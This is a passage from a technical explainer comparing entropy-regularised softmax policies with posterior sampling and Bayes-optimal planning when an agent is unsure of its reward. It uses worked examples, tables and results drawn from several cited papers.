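At low temperatures the loss is far below the bound. Müller and Cayci prove that this holds in general, because the loss shrinks like exp(−Δ/τ), apart from a slower-growing factor. Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and an inferior one in the same state. Here it is 0.5, the gap between C and A.

The expected reward in the table rises steadily as the temperature falls. Pitis proves that the true return, without the bonuses, never falls when the temperature does. Take two temperatures τ₁ < τ₂. Let J₁ and J₂ be the returns of the two softmax policies, and H₁ and H₂ their total discounted entropies. Each policy is the best one at its own temperature, so

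J₁ + τ₁H₁ ≥ J₂ + τ₁H₂

J₂ + τ₂H₂ ≥ J₁ + τ₂H₁

Adding the two inequalities gives (τ₂ − τ₁)(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0, so the policy with the higher temperature has at least as much entropy. The top inequality then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ τ₁(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0, so that policy's expected return is no higher. An agent that is unsure of the reward can apply this result to the mean reward. Its expected return is highest as the temperature approaches zero, so no intermediate temperature improves it.

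Near zero temperature, the policy puts almost all its probability on the best action unless several actions tie. Belomestny and colleagues describe the limit as roughly uniform over the best actions. It is exactly uniform when the agent makes only one choice, but over several steps, later bonuses can make the split unequal. Suppose action X leads to a room with one final action and Y leads to a room with three, and nothing in either room gives any reward. With γ = 0.9, the agent takes Y with probability 0.73 at every positive temperature. Müller and Cayci show that the limit is the optimal policy with the most total entropy.

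Designers have practical reasons to use an entropy bonus despite its drawback. According to Nachum and colleagues, entropy regularisation encourages exploration and helps stop an algorithm from settling too early on an inferior policy. Müller and Cayci add that it makes the optimisation problem better behaved, so algorithms converge faster. These are reasons to use randomness while searching for a policy, and they would apply equally if the reward were known.

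### Why the noise does not measure uncertainty

One might still hope that a softmax policy is random where the agent is unsure and sharp where it is confident. To check this, average the objective over the reward posterior. For a policy with visit frequencies m(s, a) and total discounted entropy H,

Σᵢ P(Rᵢ) [Σ m(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) + τH] = Σ m(s, a) R̄(s, a) + τH

The entropy depends on the policy and the transition probabilities, but not on which reward function is correct, so averaging over the posterior leaves it unchanged. The rewards average to R̄, as they did without the bonus, so the averaged objective does not depend on the spread of the posterior.

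An agent that knows the rewards for A, B and C are 5.5, 4.5 and 6 therefore has the same softmax policy as the agent that is unsure which of two hypotheses is true. So does an agent that thinks A's reward is equally likely to be 1,005.5 or −994.5. At a temperature of 1, all three agents take A with probability 0.33.

Learning the true rewards can even make the policy more random. Suppose there are two actions, X and Y, and two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the reward is 10 for X and 0 for Y, and under the second, it is 5 for both. The mean rewards are then 7.5 and 2.5, so at a temperature of 1 the uncertain agent takes X with probability 0.993. If it then learns that the second hypothesis is true, it has no uncertainty left, but it now takes each action with probability 0.5. The randomness depends on the gap between the mean rewards relative to the temperature.

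The softmax policy's probabilities are easy to mistake for the agent's uncertainty about which action is best, because one line of research derives the policy as a probability calculation. It treats "this action is optimal" as an unobserved event whose probability grows exponentially with expected reward. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) show that the resulting "posterior" generally has little to do with the agent's actual probability that an action is optimal. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1, a second gives either 2 or −2, and the rest give slightly less than 1. If the agent doesn't know whether the second action's reward is 2 or −2 and considers both equally likely, that action is optimal with probability one half. But its mean reward is 0, so with ten actions and a temperature of 1, the softmax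 policy takes it only 4 per cent of the time. The policy takes one of the eight actions that the agent knows to be inferior 85 per cent of the time. Tarbouriech and colleagues also criticise the calculation for leaving out the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also show how to make the policy reflect uncertainty about the reward, using an algorithm called K-learning. It is based on exponentiating the value under each hypothesis and then averaging, instead of averaging first. For a single choice, its probabilities are proportional to the average of exp(R(a)/τ) over the posterior. In the three-action example at a temperature of 1, this gives 0.54 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.02 for C. These probabilities resemble the agent's beliefs about which action is best. However, the expected reward is only 5.07, so the policy makes sense only if the agent can use what it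 finds out.

### The unit of reward matters

The softmax policy depends on the units of reward, unlike a deterministic optimal policy. If we multiply every reward by ten, to 55, 45 and 60, the softmax probability of C at a temperature of 1 rises from 0.55 to about 0.993. The agent's beliefs about the two hypotheses and its ranking of the actions do not change.

Multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by ten. Only the ratio of the two matters, so Pitis concludes that a claim about the "right" temperature is meaningless until the scale of the reward is fixed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers choose a weight for the KL penalty and may also rescale the learned reward, but Pitis points out that tuning both separately is redundant. We also can't infer an agent's confidence from its action probabilities alone, because rescaling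 the reward at a fixed temperature can make the same agent look decisive or hesitant.

### An investor who does not know the drift

Au (2026), in *Action-Space Entropy Regularization in Bayesian Markowitz*, exactly solves a problem that combines uncertainty with an entropy bonus. An investor holds a safe asset and a risky one, and knows the risky asset's volatility but not its drift, or average rate of growth. The investor tries to minimize the squared difference between final wealth and a target, starting with a normal prior over the drift and updating it while watching prices.

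Earlier work had found this problem's best sharp policy, which gives a definite position in the risky asset for each belief, level of wealth and time. Au adds the entropy bonus and finds that the investor should draw the position from a normal distribution centred on exactly the position the sharp policy gives, and that the temperature affects only the variance.

Near the best position u\*, the expected cost of holding u instead is k(u − u\*)², where k measures how quickly the cost rises. A softmax policy chooses u with probability density proportional to exp(−k(u − u\*)²/τ), which is a normal distribution with mean u\* and variance τ/(2k). In Au's problem, neither u\* nor k depends on the temperature τ, so changing τ changes the variance but not the mean. The mean stays at u\* because the cost is a symmetric parabola, unlike the cost in the two-room example.

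The policy's variance changes with the investor's beliefs, but it does not measure doubt, because it grows mainly with the size of the estimated drift, even if the drift is known. Au's formula can be used to compare two investors with one unit of time left who both estimate the Sharpe ratio (the drift in excess of the safe rate, divided by the volatility) at 1. One is certain of the estimate, and the other has a posterior variance of 1. In units of τ/(2σ²), where σ is the volatility, the certain investor's policy has a variance of 2.72 and the unsure investor's has a variance of 1.61, so the unsure investor randomises less. If both estimates are 0, the unsure investor randomises more, with a variance of 1.15 compared with 1.

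Randomising does not help this investor learn, either. The investor learns about the drift from prices, which are the same whether the position is large, small or zero, so the posterior develops the same way under any policy. Au also doubts that the noise provides robustness, since it can increase losses as easily as reduce them. The result does not apply to an agent that must try an action to learn its reward.

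### Pitis's case for softmax

None of this rules out an agent that values the freedom to choose for its own sake. Pitis gives the best argument for building such an agent, but concedes that the entropy bonus conflicts with standard decision theory. Under the independence axiom of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent that prefers one prospect to another should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third prospect. A lottery is therefore worth the weighted average of the values of its outcomes. At a temperature of 1, the softmax agent effectively holds a lottery over A, B and C with an average value of 5.65. Under the soft Bellman equation, however, the agent values having the choice at 6.60, more than a guaranteed 6.

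Pitis's solution is to distinguish chance from choice. The independence axiom applies to chance, meaning random events in the environment, when the agent follows a definite plan. Other axioms apply where the agent chooses. Two of them are versions of a principle known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):

- Policy IIA: the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values.
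- Value IIA: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.

Pitis adds two monotonicity axioms. A better action must get a higher probability, and improving an option must not lower the value of the whole choice. With at least three actions, these axioms hold if and only if the agent uses a softmax policy, values its choices with an entropy bonus and obeys the soft Bellman equation.

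Part of the proof is easy to follow. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of the probabilities of two actions whose values differ by d. The ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C must equal the ratio of A to C, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, and so the policy is softmax. (Thompson sampling fails this test, as Pitis shows with an example in which a third action changes the ratio between the other two.)

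Nothing so far implies an entropy bonus. An agent could choose by softmax and still value its choice at the plain average, 5.65. The Value IIA axiom rules this out. Together with the other axioms, it implies that removing an action with probability p reduces the value of the agent's choice by −τ log(1 − p). In the three-action example, removing C would reduce the value by 0.79, and removing A would reduce it by 0.40. An agent that maximises expected reward would lose 0.5 if C were removed, because it would have to take A instead. It would lose nothing if only A were removed, because it never takes A when C is available.

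Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption and acknowledges that much of the result depends on it. Suppose an agent has several equally good actions and values the choice among them at the plain average of their values. Removing one action then causes no loss, whether there are two actions or ten. But each action has a probability of one half if there are two and one tenth if there are ten, so the probability can't depend only on the loss, as the axiom requires. To satisfy the axiom, the agent has to put some value on having duplicates. Pitis offers two alternative axioms but shows that, given the other assumptions, they are equivalent to Value IIA. He also acknowledges that the theorem assumes choice is valuable and does not explain why.

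He justifies the premise by arguing that an agent with options can adapt later, unlike one facing a fixed lottery. This is a good reason to keep options open, but expected reward already accounts for it. In the three-action example, the more reliable informant's advice was worth 2 without any bonus. If no information is coming, the options have no extra value. The entropy bonus, however, adds the same 0.95 for the same action probabilities whether or not the agent will learn anything.

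The monotonicity axiom for policies also builds in randomness, because it requires that a better action always get a higher probability. An agent that always takes C gives A and B the same probability, zero, although A is better than B. To satisfy the axiom, it would have to take A some of the time, even though it expects more from C. This requirement rules out a sharp policy, which, as Pitis notes, satisfies Value IIA when there are no ties, since the best action has probability one and is the only one whose removal loses any value. The theorem shows that an agent that must spread its probability in this way, and that values its options accordingly, has to use softmax. It leaves the temperature open, and none of the axioms refers to uncertainty about the reward.

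### Eleven answers, ten of them the same

Even for an agent that should choose at random, softmax can give bad results when some actions are near-copies of others. Pitis describes a language model with eleven candidate answers of equal value. Ten are paraphrases of one another, and the eleventh has a different meaning. The softmax policy gives each answer the same probability, so the model gives some version of the repeated answer 91 per cent of the time and the different one 9 per cent. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after an example in which a commuter becomes more likely to take the bus because the company paints half its buses another colour.

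The entropy bonus doesn't reduce expected reward when all the answers are equally good, but it does when the eleventh is better. If the eleventh answer's value is higher by 1, its probability rises only to 21 per cent at a temperature of 1. Its advantage would have to be log 10, or about 2.3, for that probability to reach one half. A policy that always picked the highest-value answer would choose it however small its advantage and however many paraphrases the list contained.

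Pitis suggests grouping similar answers, choosing a group and then choosing within it. In this method, known in economics as the nested logit model, a separate parameter controls how strongly the number of answers in a group affects the choice between groups. At one extreme the method reproduces the 91 per cent, and at the other it splits the probability evenly between the two groups. Someone still has to decide which answers count as the same, and that can't be determined from the rewards or the agent's beliefs about them.

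## Is a mixture of sharp policies the same as an entropy-regularised policy?

A mixture of sharp policies usually differs from an entropy-regularised policy, although the two can look identical when the agent chooses only once. An agent that follows a mixture draws a complete plan at random and carries it out, while an entropy-regularised agent draws a new action each time it has to choose. The probabilities in a mixture can also reflect the agent's beliefs about the reward, whereas those in an entropy-regularised policy depend only on the mean reward and the temperature.

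### From uncertain rewards to uncertain policies

Every candidate reward function has at least one optimal sharp policy. If we pick one for each candidate and give it that candidate's posterior probability, we get a probability distribution over policies. In the three-action example, "take A" has probability 0.55, "take B" has 0.45 and "take C" has 0.

Posterior sampling means drawing one policy from this distribution and following it, which is equivalent to drawing one reward function and planning as if it were correct. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe it for a task repeated in episodes, where the agent draws a new policy before each one, using everything it has seen so far.

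For a single choice, posterior sampling is a poor way to collect reward. Its expected reward is 5.05, compared with 5.65 for the softmax policy at a temperature of 1 and 6 for taking C. No temperature makes the softmax policy match posterior sampling, because softmax gives C the highest probability at every temperature and posterior sampling never takes C.

Researchers use posterior sampling mainly because it helps an agent explore, and an agent that chooses only once has no use for what it finds out.

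### Keeping a policy or redrawing actions

Over several steps, it matters how long the agent keeps the policy it has drawn. It can commit, by drawing one sharp policy and keeping it, or resample, by drawing a new action at every visit to a state.

In the two-room example, the best policy is to stay in the first room forever under hypothesis 1 and to leave at once under hypothesis 2. An agent that draws one of these policies and keeps it has an expected return of 0.55 × 11 + 0.45 × 9 = 10.1. An agent that redraws at every step has the same action probabilities on the first step, but it stays with a probability of only 0.55 each time, so it soon leaves and its expected return is 9.22.

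Tarbouriech and colleagues give an example in which this is much worse. The reward at the far end of their corridor is either +1 or −1, and the agent doesn't know which. An agent that samples one hypothesis and commits to it walks the whole way half the time. An agent that resamples at every step leaves with probability one half each time, so it reaches the end of a ten-step corridor about once in 1,000 attempts. Usually it either leaves at once or takes a few penalised steps and then gives up. Giving up partway is not optimal under either of the agent's own hypotheses.

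An agent can avoid this without fixing its policy in advance. In Tarbouriech and colleagues' method, the agent chooses each action with the probability that it is optimal, given that all its earlier actions were optimal too. At the start of the corridor, it walks on with probability one half. After one step, that probability is 1, because walking that far was optimal only if the reward is +1. They prove that, averaged over many runs, this policy visits each state and takes each action there as often as posterior sampling does.

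### Random values that reproduce softmax

In one well-known case, taking the best action under randomly drawn values gives exactly the softmax policy. The values need noise from a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extremes such as the largest of many measurements. To draw from it, take a random number U between 0 and 1 and compute

G = −log(−log U)

The Gumbel noise G has a mean of about 0.58 and a variance of π²/6, so its standard deviation is about 1.28 (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021, *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*). If the agent draws a separate G for each action and takes the action with the largest Q(a) + τG, it takes each action with its softmax probability at temperature τ. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) formally states this result, known as the Gumbel-max trick.

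This works because −log U behaves like the time until an alarm goes off, where the alarm is equally likely to go off at any moment and takes one minute on average. If E is this time, then G = −log E. The action with the largest Q(a) − τ log E is the one with the smallest E / exp(Q(a)/τ), which is the waiting time for an alarm that runs exp(Q(a)/τ) times as fast. The chance that a particular alarm goes off first is its speed divided by the total speed of all the alarms, which is the softmax formula.

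In the three-action example at a temperature of 1, the noise makes C the best action 55 per cent of the time. Someone who couldn't see the noise would think the agent was choosing at random, although it takes the best action every time.

Economists call this a random utility model. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 described people as drawing their preferences at random and then choosing the best option. Thurstone used normally distributed noise. In 1959 Duncan Luce started from a weaker form of the Policy IIA axiom. This weaker form requires only that the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available. McFadden proved that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, the random utility model agrees with Luce's only if the noise is Gumbel. (He calls it Weibull,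 but gives the Gumbel formula.) Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, adds that this holds for choices among three options, but that other noise distributions also work for choices between two.

A reward posterior could have this shape if the agent believed that each action's reward equals a known mean plus independent Gumbel noise, with the same spread for every action. Posterior sampling would then match softmax for a single choice. But this is a special belief, and the agent in the three-action example doesn't hold it. In that example, A's reward is high exactly when B's isn't, and the agent is certain of C's reward.

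### How a third action changes the odds

Pitis gives a small example in which no softmax policy can match posterior sampling. Action X has a reward of 2 or 5, action Y has a reward of 0 or 4, and action Z always has a reward of 3. The rewards of X and Y are independent, and each is equally likely to take either of its values, so there are four equally likely cases.

| X | Y | Z | Best of X and Y | Best of all three |
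|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | X | Z |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Y | Y |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | X | X |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | X | X |

If only X and Y are available, X is best in three cases out of four, so posterior sampling picks X over Y at odds of 3 to 1. If Z is also available, the odds fall to 2 to 1, because Z is best in the one case where X had won with a low reward, and Y is still best in one case. A softmax policy uses only the mean rewards, which are 3.5 for X and 2 for Y. At a temperature of 1, it picks X over Y at odds of about 4.5 to 1, whether or not Z is available.

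This breaks Luce's axiom, but the axiom isn't always desirable, as the example of the red and blue buses showed. The economist Gérard Debreu raised that objection to Luce's model in 1960. A distribution over sharp policies avoids the problem because a duplicate can take probability only from the action it duplicates.

### Fresh noise and fixed preferences

John Rust applied Gumbel noise to sequences of choices in a 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists in this tradition assume people follow sharp policies but act on information the economist can't see. This assumption leads to the soft Bellman equation and the softmax policy, which, Pitis notes, econometricians derived decades before reinforcement learning adopted them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves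 that Gumbel noise with a mean of zero and a scale of 1 leads to exactly the same behaviour as an entropy bonus at a temperature of 1. No one can therefore tell from a record of states and actions which of the two produced it.

The two agents' scores nevertheless come partly from different sources. In the three-action example, an agent that sees its Gumbel noise before choosing expects a total of 6.60, with 5.65 from the mean rewards and 0.95 from the noise, because it tends to take actions for which the noise is favourable. The entropy-regularised agent also scores 6.60, but its 0.95 is a bonus the designer added.

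In both Rust's approach and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the noise is independent from one period to the next. It therefore doesn't represent uncertainty about a fixed reward function, which would stay the same across periods.

McFadden points out that if we see each person choose only once, a person who redraws their preferences for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed preferences. The equivalence fails if each person chooses repeatedly. Someone with fixed preferences who took A yesterday will take A again today, while someone who redraws will take A with a probability of 0.33, whatever they did yesterday.

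Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use this difference to predict what people will do. They give the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. A softmax model that treats each day's choice as a new draw still confidently predicts B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person has drawn a whole policy, with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return. After four days, policies that take route A have become more probable, so their model predicts A. In tests with the cooking game Overcooked, their model predicted real players far better than the softmax model did, and about as well as a model that had learned from much more data on human play.

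### Tolpin's weighting of whole policies

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, uses the same weighting to decide what an agent should do. He gives each sharp policy a probability proportional to exp(J(π)), where J(π) is its expected return. The probability of an action in a given state is the total probability of the policies that take it there. He calls the result the "optimal stochastic policy under preference uncertainty". He attributes its randomness to uncertainty about which sharp policy is best, not to entropy regularisation.

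When the agent makes only one choice, each sharp policy is a single action, so Tolpin's formula gives the softmax policy at a temperature of 1. The two methods can differ when the agent may return to a state. In his example, the agent can either collect a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or wait. Waiting gives no reward, and it returns the agent to the same choice with probability one half and otherwise ends the episode.

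The two sharp policies are always collecting, which has an expected return of 1, and always waiting, which has an expected return of 0. Their weights are therefore e and 1, so the probability of collecting is e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73, regardless of how likely the agent is to return.

With an entropy bonus at a temperature of 1, the soft Bellman equation for the value V of this state is

V = log(exp(V/2) + exp(1))

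where V/2 is the value of waiting. The solution is V ≈ 1.60, and the probability of collecting is exp(1 − V) ≈ 0.55. Waiting is more attractive than under Tolpin's formula because it may lead to another random choice, which earns another bonus.

Tolpin attributes the difference to commitment. If the agent has drawn the policy that waits, it must wait every time it returns, whereas an entropy-regularised agent draws again. But when his program acts, it doesn't commit either. While it is learning, each simulated policy keeps the action that it first drew for a state. Once it has finished, it draws a new action from the learned probabilities at every visit. For an agent that collects with a probability of 0.73 at each visit, the expected return v satisfies

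v = 0.73 + 0.27 × ½ × v

which gives about 0.84.

| What the agent does | Probability of collecting | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Always collects | 1 | 1 |
| Draws a policy with Tolpin's weights and keeps it | 0.73, once | 0.73 |
| Redraws at every visit with the same odds | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Uses an entropy bonus at a temperature of 1 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Redrawing helps here because an agent that waited by mistake may get another chance to act. It hurt in the two-room example, where the better policy earns more reward only if the agent keeps to it. Tolpin suggests letting the agent occasionally redraw an action when it returns to a state, because committing early to an action that does nothing makes the method brittle.

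Part of the gap between 0.73 and 0.55 also arises because Tolpin's 0.73 is a share of policies, while 0.55 is a share of visits. Agents committed to waiting return to the state more often than agents that collect and finish, so they account for a larger share of visits than of policies. In this example, the expected number of visits per run is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 2 = 1.27. The agent therefore collects on 0.73/1.27, or about 58 per cent, of its visits, much closer to the entropy-regularised agent's 55 per cent.

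### Where Tolpin's randomness comes from

Tolpin calls his distribution over policies a posterior, but he calculates it from one known reward function and doesn't use evidence about the reward. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf instead use demonstrations to update the probabilities of the policies that the demonstrator might be following. They then use a prior on how close the demonstrator comes to the optimum to convert these into probabilities for the candidate reward functions.

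Suppose we apply the formula to an agent that is unsure of the reward, using its expected return averaged over the posterior. Then only the mean reward affects the resulting policy, as with the entropy bonus. In the three-action example, the formula therefore gives the softmax probabilities rather than the 0.55, 0.45 and 0 that follow from the agent's beliefs.

The randomness comes from an entropy term after all. Suppose we choose the probabilities p(π) of the sharp policies to maximise

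Σ p(π) J(π) + H(p)

This is the one-choice problem from the previous section, with policies in place of actions, so its solution is proportional to exp(J(π)). Laidlaw and Dragan write this kind of objective for their own distribution and describe it as maximising expected return while keeping the policies diverse. In the example with the returning state, Tolpin's mixture loses 0.27 of expected return but gains 0.58 of entropy.

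Tolpin is right that this differs from the usual entropy bonus. In the earlier example, where X leads to one final action, Y leads to three and nothing gives any reward, the usual bonus made the agent take Y with probability 0.73. Under Tolpin's formula the probability is 0.5, because a sharp policy has to specify one of the three final actions even if it never takes Y, so three policies start with X and three start with Y. A related difference appeared in his experiments in small grid worlds. Agents trained with soft actor-critic sometimes walked into the edge of the grid, which gained them entropy while losing little reward, but agents trained with Tolpin's method mostly avoided this.

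Adding independent Gumbel noise to the return of every sharp policy and picking the best one gives Tolpin's probabilities (the Gumbel-max trick), but this noise doesn't describe uncertainty about the reward function. Policies that agree in most states earn mostly the same rewards, so an agent that is unsure of the reward function can't treat their returns as independent. With 10 states and 4 actions, the returns of more than a million sharp policies depend on only 40 rewards. Some other reward posterior could produce the same probabilities, since we could pair every policy with a reward function that makes it optimal and give that function the policy's probability. But the calculation gives the agent no reason to believe that posterior.

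Tolpin assumes that the size of a reward reflects the strength of a preference, so a small difference in return means a weak preference between two policies. He acknowledges that the method works best when this assumption holds.

### What the experiments compare

Tolpin compared his method with soft actor-critic on several standard problems. Computing the weight of every sharp policy is impractical, so he trained a neural network to approximate the action probabilities those weights would give. He trained each method 25 times on each problem and evaluated every trained policy on 10,000 episodes. He cautions that the two methods optimise different objectives, so the results show how their behaviour differs, not which is better.

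In Blackjack, the player draws cards and tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The best possible policy has an expected return of −0.06. Tolpin varied the temperature of soft actor-critic directly, but for his own method he multiplied the rewards by 10 or 100, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by that number.

| Temperature | Tolpin's method | Soft actor-critic |
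|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.19 | −0.32 |
| 0.1 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.08 |

At a temperature of 1, Tolpin's method won 38 per cent of its games, soft actor-critic won 31 per cent, and the best policy won 42 per cent. At lower temperatures, the advantage of Tolpin's method over soft actor-critic disappeared. The difference in the last row is about as large as the variation between training runs.

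We can't learn much about the formula itself from these figures, because an agent that followed it exactly would play Blackjack almost at random. Suppose a certain hand comes up in one game in a hundred, and the wrong choice there lowers the return by 0.5 on average. The wrong choice then lowers the whole policy's expected return by only 0.005, so at a temperature of 1 the formula makes the right choice exp(0.005), or 1.005, times as likely as the wrong one. Most situations in Blackjack are rarer than this. With an entropy bonus, the two actions are compared once the hand has come up, and the right one is exp(0.5), or 1.65, times as likely. Tolpin's program may play so much better than the formula implies because it scores policies on individual simulated games, where a wrong choice has its full effect whenever the hand comes up.

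In Triangle Tireworld, the agent drives through a network of one-way roads and may get a flat tyre on the way. Some locations have a spare. Reaching the goal pays 10, getting stuck costs 10 and each step costs 0.1. Here Tolpin divided the rewards by five for his own method, which is the same as raising the temperature to 5. For soft actor-critic he lowered the temperature to 0.2. The average returns, in the original units, were:

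| Instance | Tolpin's method, temperature 5 | Tolpin's method, temperature 1 | Soft actor-critic, temperature 1 | Soft actor-critic, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | −0.80 | 1.27 | −0.26 |
| 4 | −1.64 | −4.51 | −1.90 | −7.25 |
| 7 | −1.04 | −2.91 | −1.35 | −7.49 |
| 10 | −5.02 | −6.14 | −5.27 | −8.83 |

At the one temperature both methods share, soft actor-critic did better on all four instances. On the first, it reached the goal 58 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for Tolpin's method.

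Both methods did worse at their lower temperature, which is the opposite of what their objectives imply. With an exact solution, lowering the temperature never lowers the expected return, whether the policy is entropy-regularised or drawn with Tolpin's weights. The programs were probably failing to find good policies. Tolpin gives this explanation for soft actor-critic, which he reports struggled at a temperature of 0.2. For his own method, he explains that large rewards concentrate the distribution on very few policies, and that the results then vary a lot between training runs. But if the program had concentrated on the right policies, its returns would have gone up.

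## Does the answer change if the agent can learn the reward by acting?

Learning can change which action is best, but the agent still has no reason to choose at random. In the earlier proof, the agent got no new evidence about the reward while acting. Now suppose the agent with three actions chooses twice and sees what it earns each time. If it takes A first, it expects 5.5 and learns from the payoff which hypothesis is correct, because A pays 10 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2. It can then take whichever of A or B pays 10, so its expected total is 15.5. If it takes C first, it learns nothing and should take C again, for a total of 12.

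| First-round rule | A | B | C | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 15.05 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14.5 |
| Softmax over mean rewards, temperature 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 13.5 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The totals assume that the agent makes the best choice in the second round. Each random rule's total is a weighted average of 15.5, 14.5 and 12, so none can beat always taking A in the first round. Posterior sampling did worse than softmax when there was only one round, but it does better here because it never takes C in the first round.

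### Beliefs as part of the state

The general argument treats the agent's beliefs as part of the state. Let b be the agent's current reward posterior. When the agent takes an action and sees a reward r and a next state s′, Bayes' rule turns b into a new posterior b′. The best achievable value then satisfies

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R̄_b(s, a) + γ Σ P(r, s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

where R̄_b is the mean reward under the beliefs b, and the sum runs over everything the agent might see next. The agent can calculate all these probabilities. In the example, it knows that A will pay 10 with probability 0.55, and it knows what it would believe afterwards.

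This is the Bellman equation of an ordinary MDP with a larger state. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the pair of state and beliefs a hyper-state, and the larger problem a Bayes-adaptive MDP. The expression in brackets is a single number for each action. A random choice gets an average of these numbers, which can't exceed the largest, so the agent loses nothing by always taking an action with the highest number. The resulting policy is sharp, but it depends on what the agent has seen so far. (It therefore needs an agent that can remember.)

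Unknown dynamics don't change this, because b can cover the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. Agents commonly represent such beliefs by counting how often each next state has followed an action. If the agent starts with a count of 1 for each of two next states and then sees the first one three times, it gives that state a probability of 4/5 for the next transition. Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, treat both rewards and transitions as unknown and write the policy as a function of the whole history. A Bayes-optimal agent can again take whichever action has the highest value given that history.

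The mean reward alone no longer determines the policy, though. An agent that knew the rewards were 5.5, 4.5 and 6 would take C twice, whereas the uncertain agent takes A first. Averaging the rewards before planning was valid in the earlier proof because the visit frequencies were the same under every hypothesis. An agent that sees its payoffs uses them to choose its later actions, so its visit frequencies depend on which hypothesis is correct.

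This agent's first payoff determines its second action, so it makes no random draw. Someone who saw its actions but not its payoffs might still think it was choosing at random, because after taking A in the first round, it takes A again with probability 0.55 and switches to B with probability 0.45, the same probabilities as in posterior sampling.

### When information is worth its price

Taking A first gives 0.5 less expected reward than taking C, but it raises the second payoff from 6 to 10. If the second round is weighted by γ relative to the first, the information adds 4γ, so the agent should take A first if γ is above 0.125.

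With one choice left, the hedge, C, is best when the probability of hypothesis 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. With two choices left and no discounting, the agent should start with A if this probability is above 0.5 and with B if it is below. It can get at least 15 this way, so starting with C is never best.

An agent may still choose not to learn if the hedge, C, pays enough. With two rounds, taking C both times beats trying A first if C pays more than 7.75. With ten rounds, the threshold rises to 9.55. Above the threshold, the agent takes C every time and never finds out which of the other actions pays 10. This is the right choice given its beliefs, because it expects to lose more reward by trying A than it would gain later from what it learned. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues make the general point that an algorithm can perform close to the Bayesian optimum and still never find the policy that is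 optimal in the true environment.

### The Gittins index

For one class of problems, there is an exact solution that avoids planning over all the agent's beliefs at once. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the same few actions, or arms, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. In 1979 John Gittins showed how to calculate a number for each arm separately, based only on what the agent believes about that arm. This number, the Gittins index, is the largest achievable value of

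expected discounted reward from the arm / expected discounted number of pulls

over all rules for when to stop pulling it. If the arms are independent and only the chosen arm changes, always pulling the arm with the highest index maximises expected discounted reward.

The three-action example doesn't qualify, because trying A also reveals B's reward. Suppose instead that A and B are independent. A always gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.55 and otherwise always gives 0, and B does the same with probability 0.45. Let γ be 0.9. The best stopping rule for A is to stop if the first reward is 0 and otherwise to continue forever. Its expected discounted reward is 0.55 × 100 = 55, and its expected discounted number of pulls is 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 1 = 5.95, so A's index is 55 / 5.95 ≈ 9.24. The same calculation gives 8.91 for B, and C's index is 6.

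The agent should therefore try A first and keep choosing it if it yields a reward. If it doesn't, the agent should try B, and choose C only if both fail. C comes last even though it has the highest mean reward at the start. The index accounts for the agent's uncertainty, and the rule it produces is deterministic.

### Why practitioners still randomise

Outside such special cases, exact planning over beliefs usually requires far too much computation. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that if the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, the number of reachable hyper-states grows at each step by a factor equal to the number of states. With 10 states and a horizon of 10 steps, the agent can reach 10 billion hyper-states. O'Donoghue and colleagues add that a direct approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy can fail badly without enough computing power.

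Simplifying the calculation can remove the agent's reason to learn. One shortcut is to find the optimal action values under each hypothesis and average them over the posterior. This in effect assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after the next action. In the two-round example, it gives 15.5 for A, 14.5 for B and 6 + 10 = 16 for C. The agent takes C, expecting to know the correct hypothesis by the second round, but learns nothing from it. It takes C every time, however many rounds there are, so its policy is deterministic but bad.

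Fellows and colleagues prove that methods built on this shortcut can be arbitrarily far from optimal. Their counterexample is the problem with a tiger behind one door, where an agent that expects to learn the tiger's location without a penalty has no reason to accept one for listening. They also built a larger version, in which an agent searches a 7 × 7 grid for four victims while avoiding eight hazards. An existing method that relied on the shortcut never learned to listen, but their own method, which conditions on the history, did.

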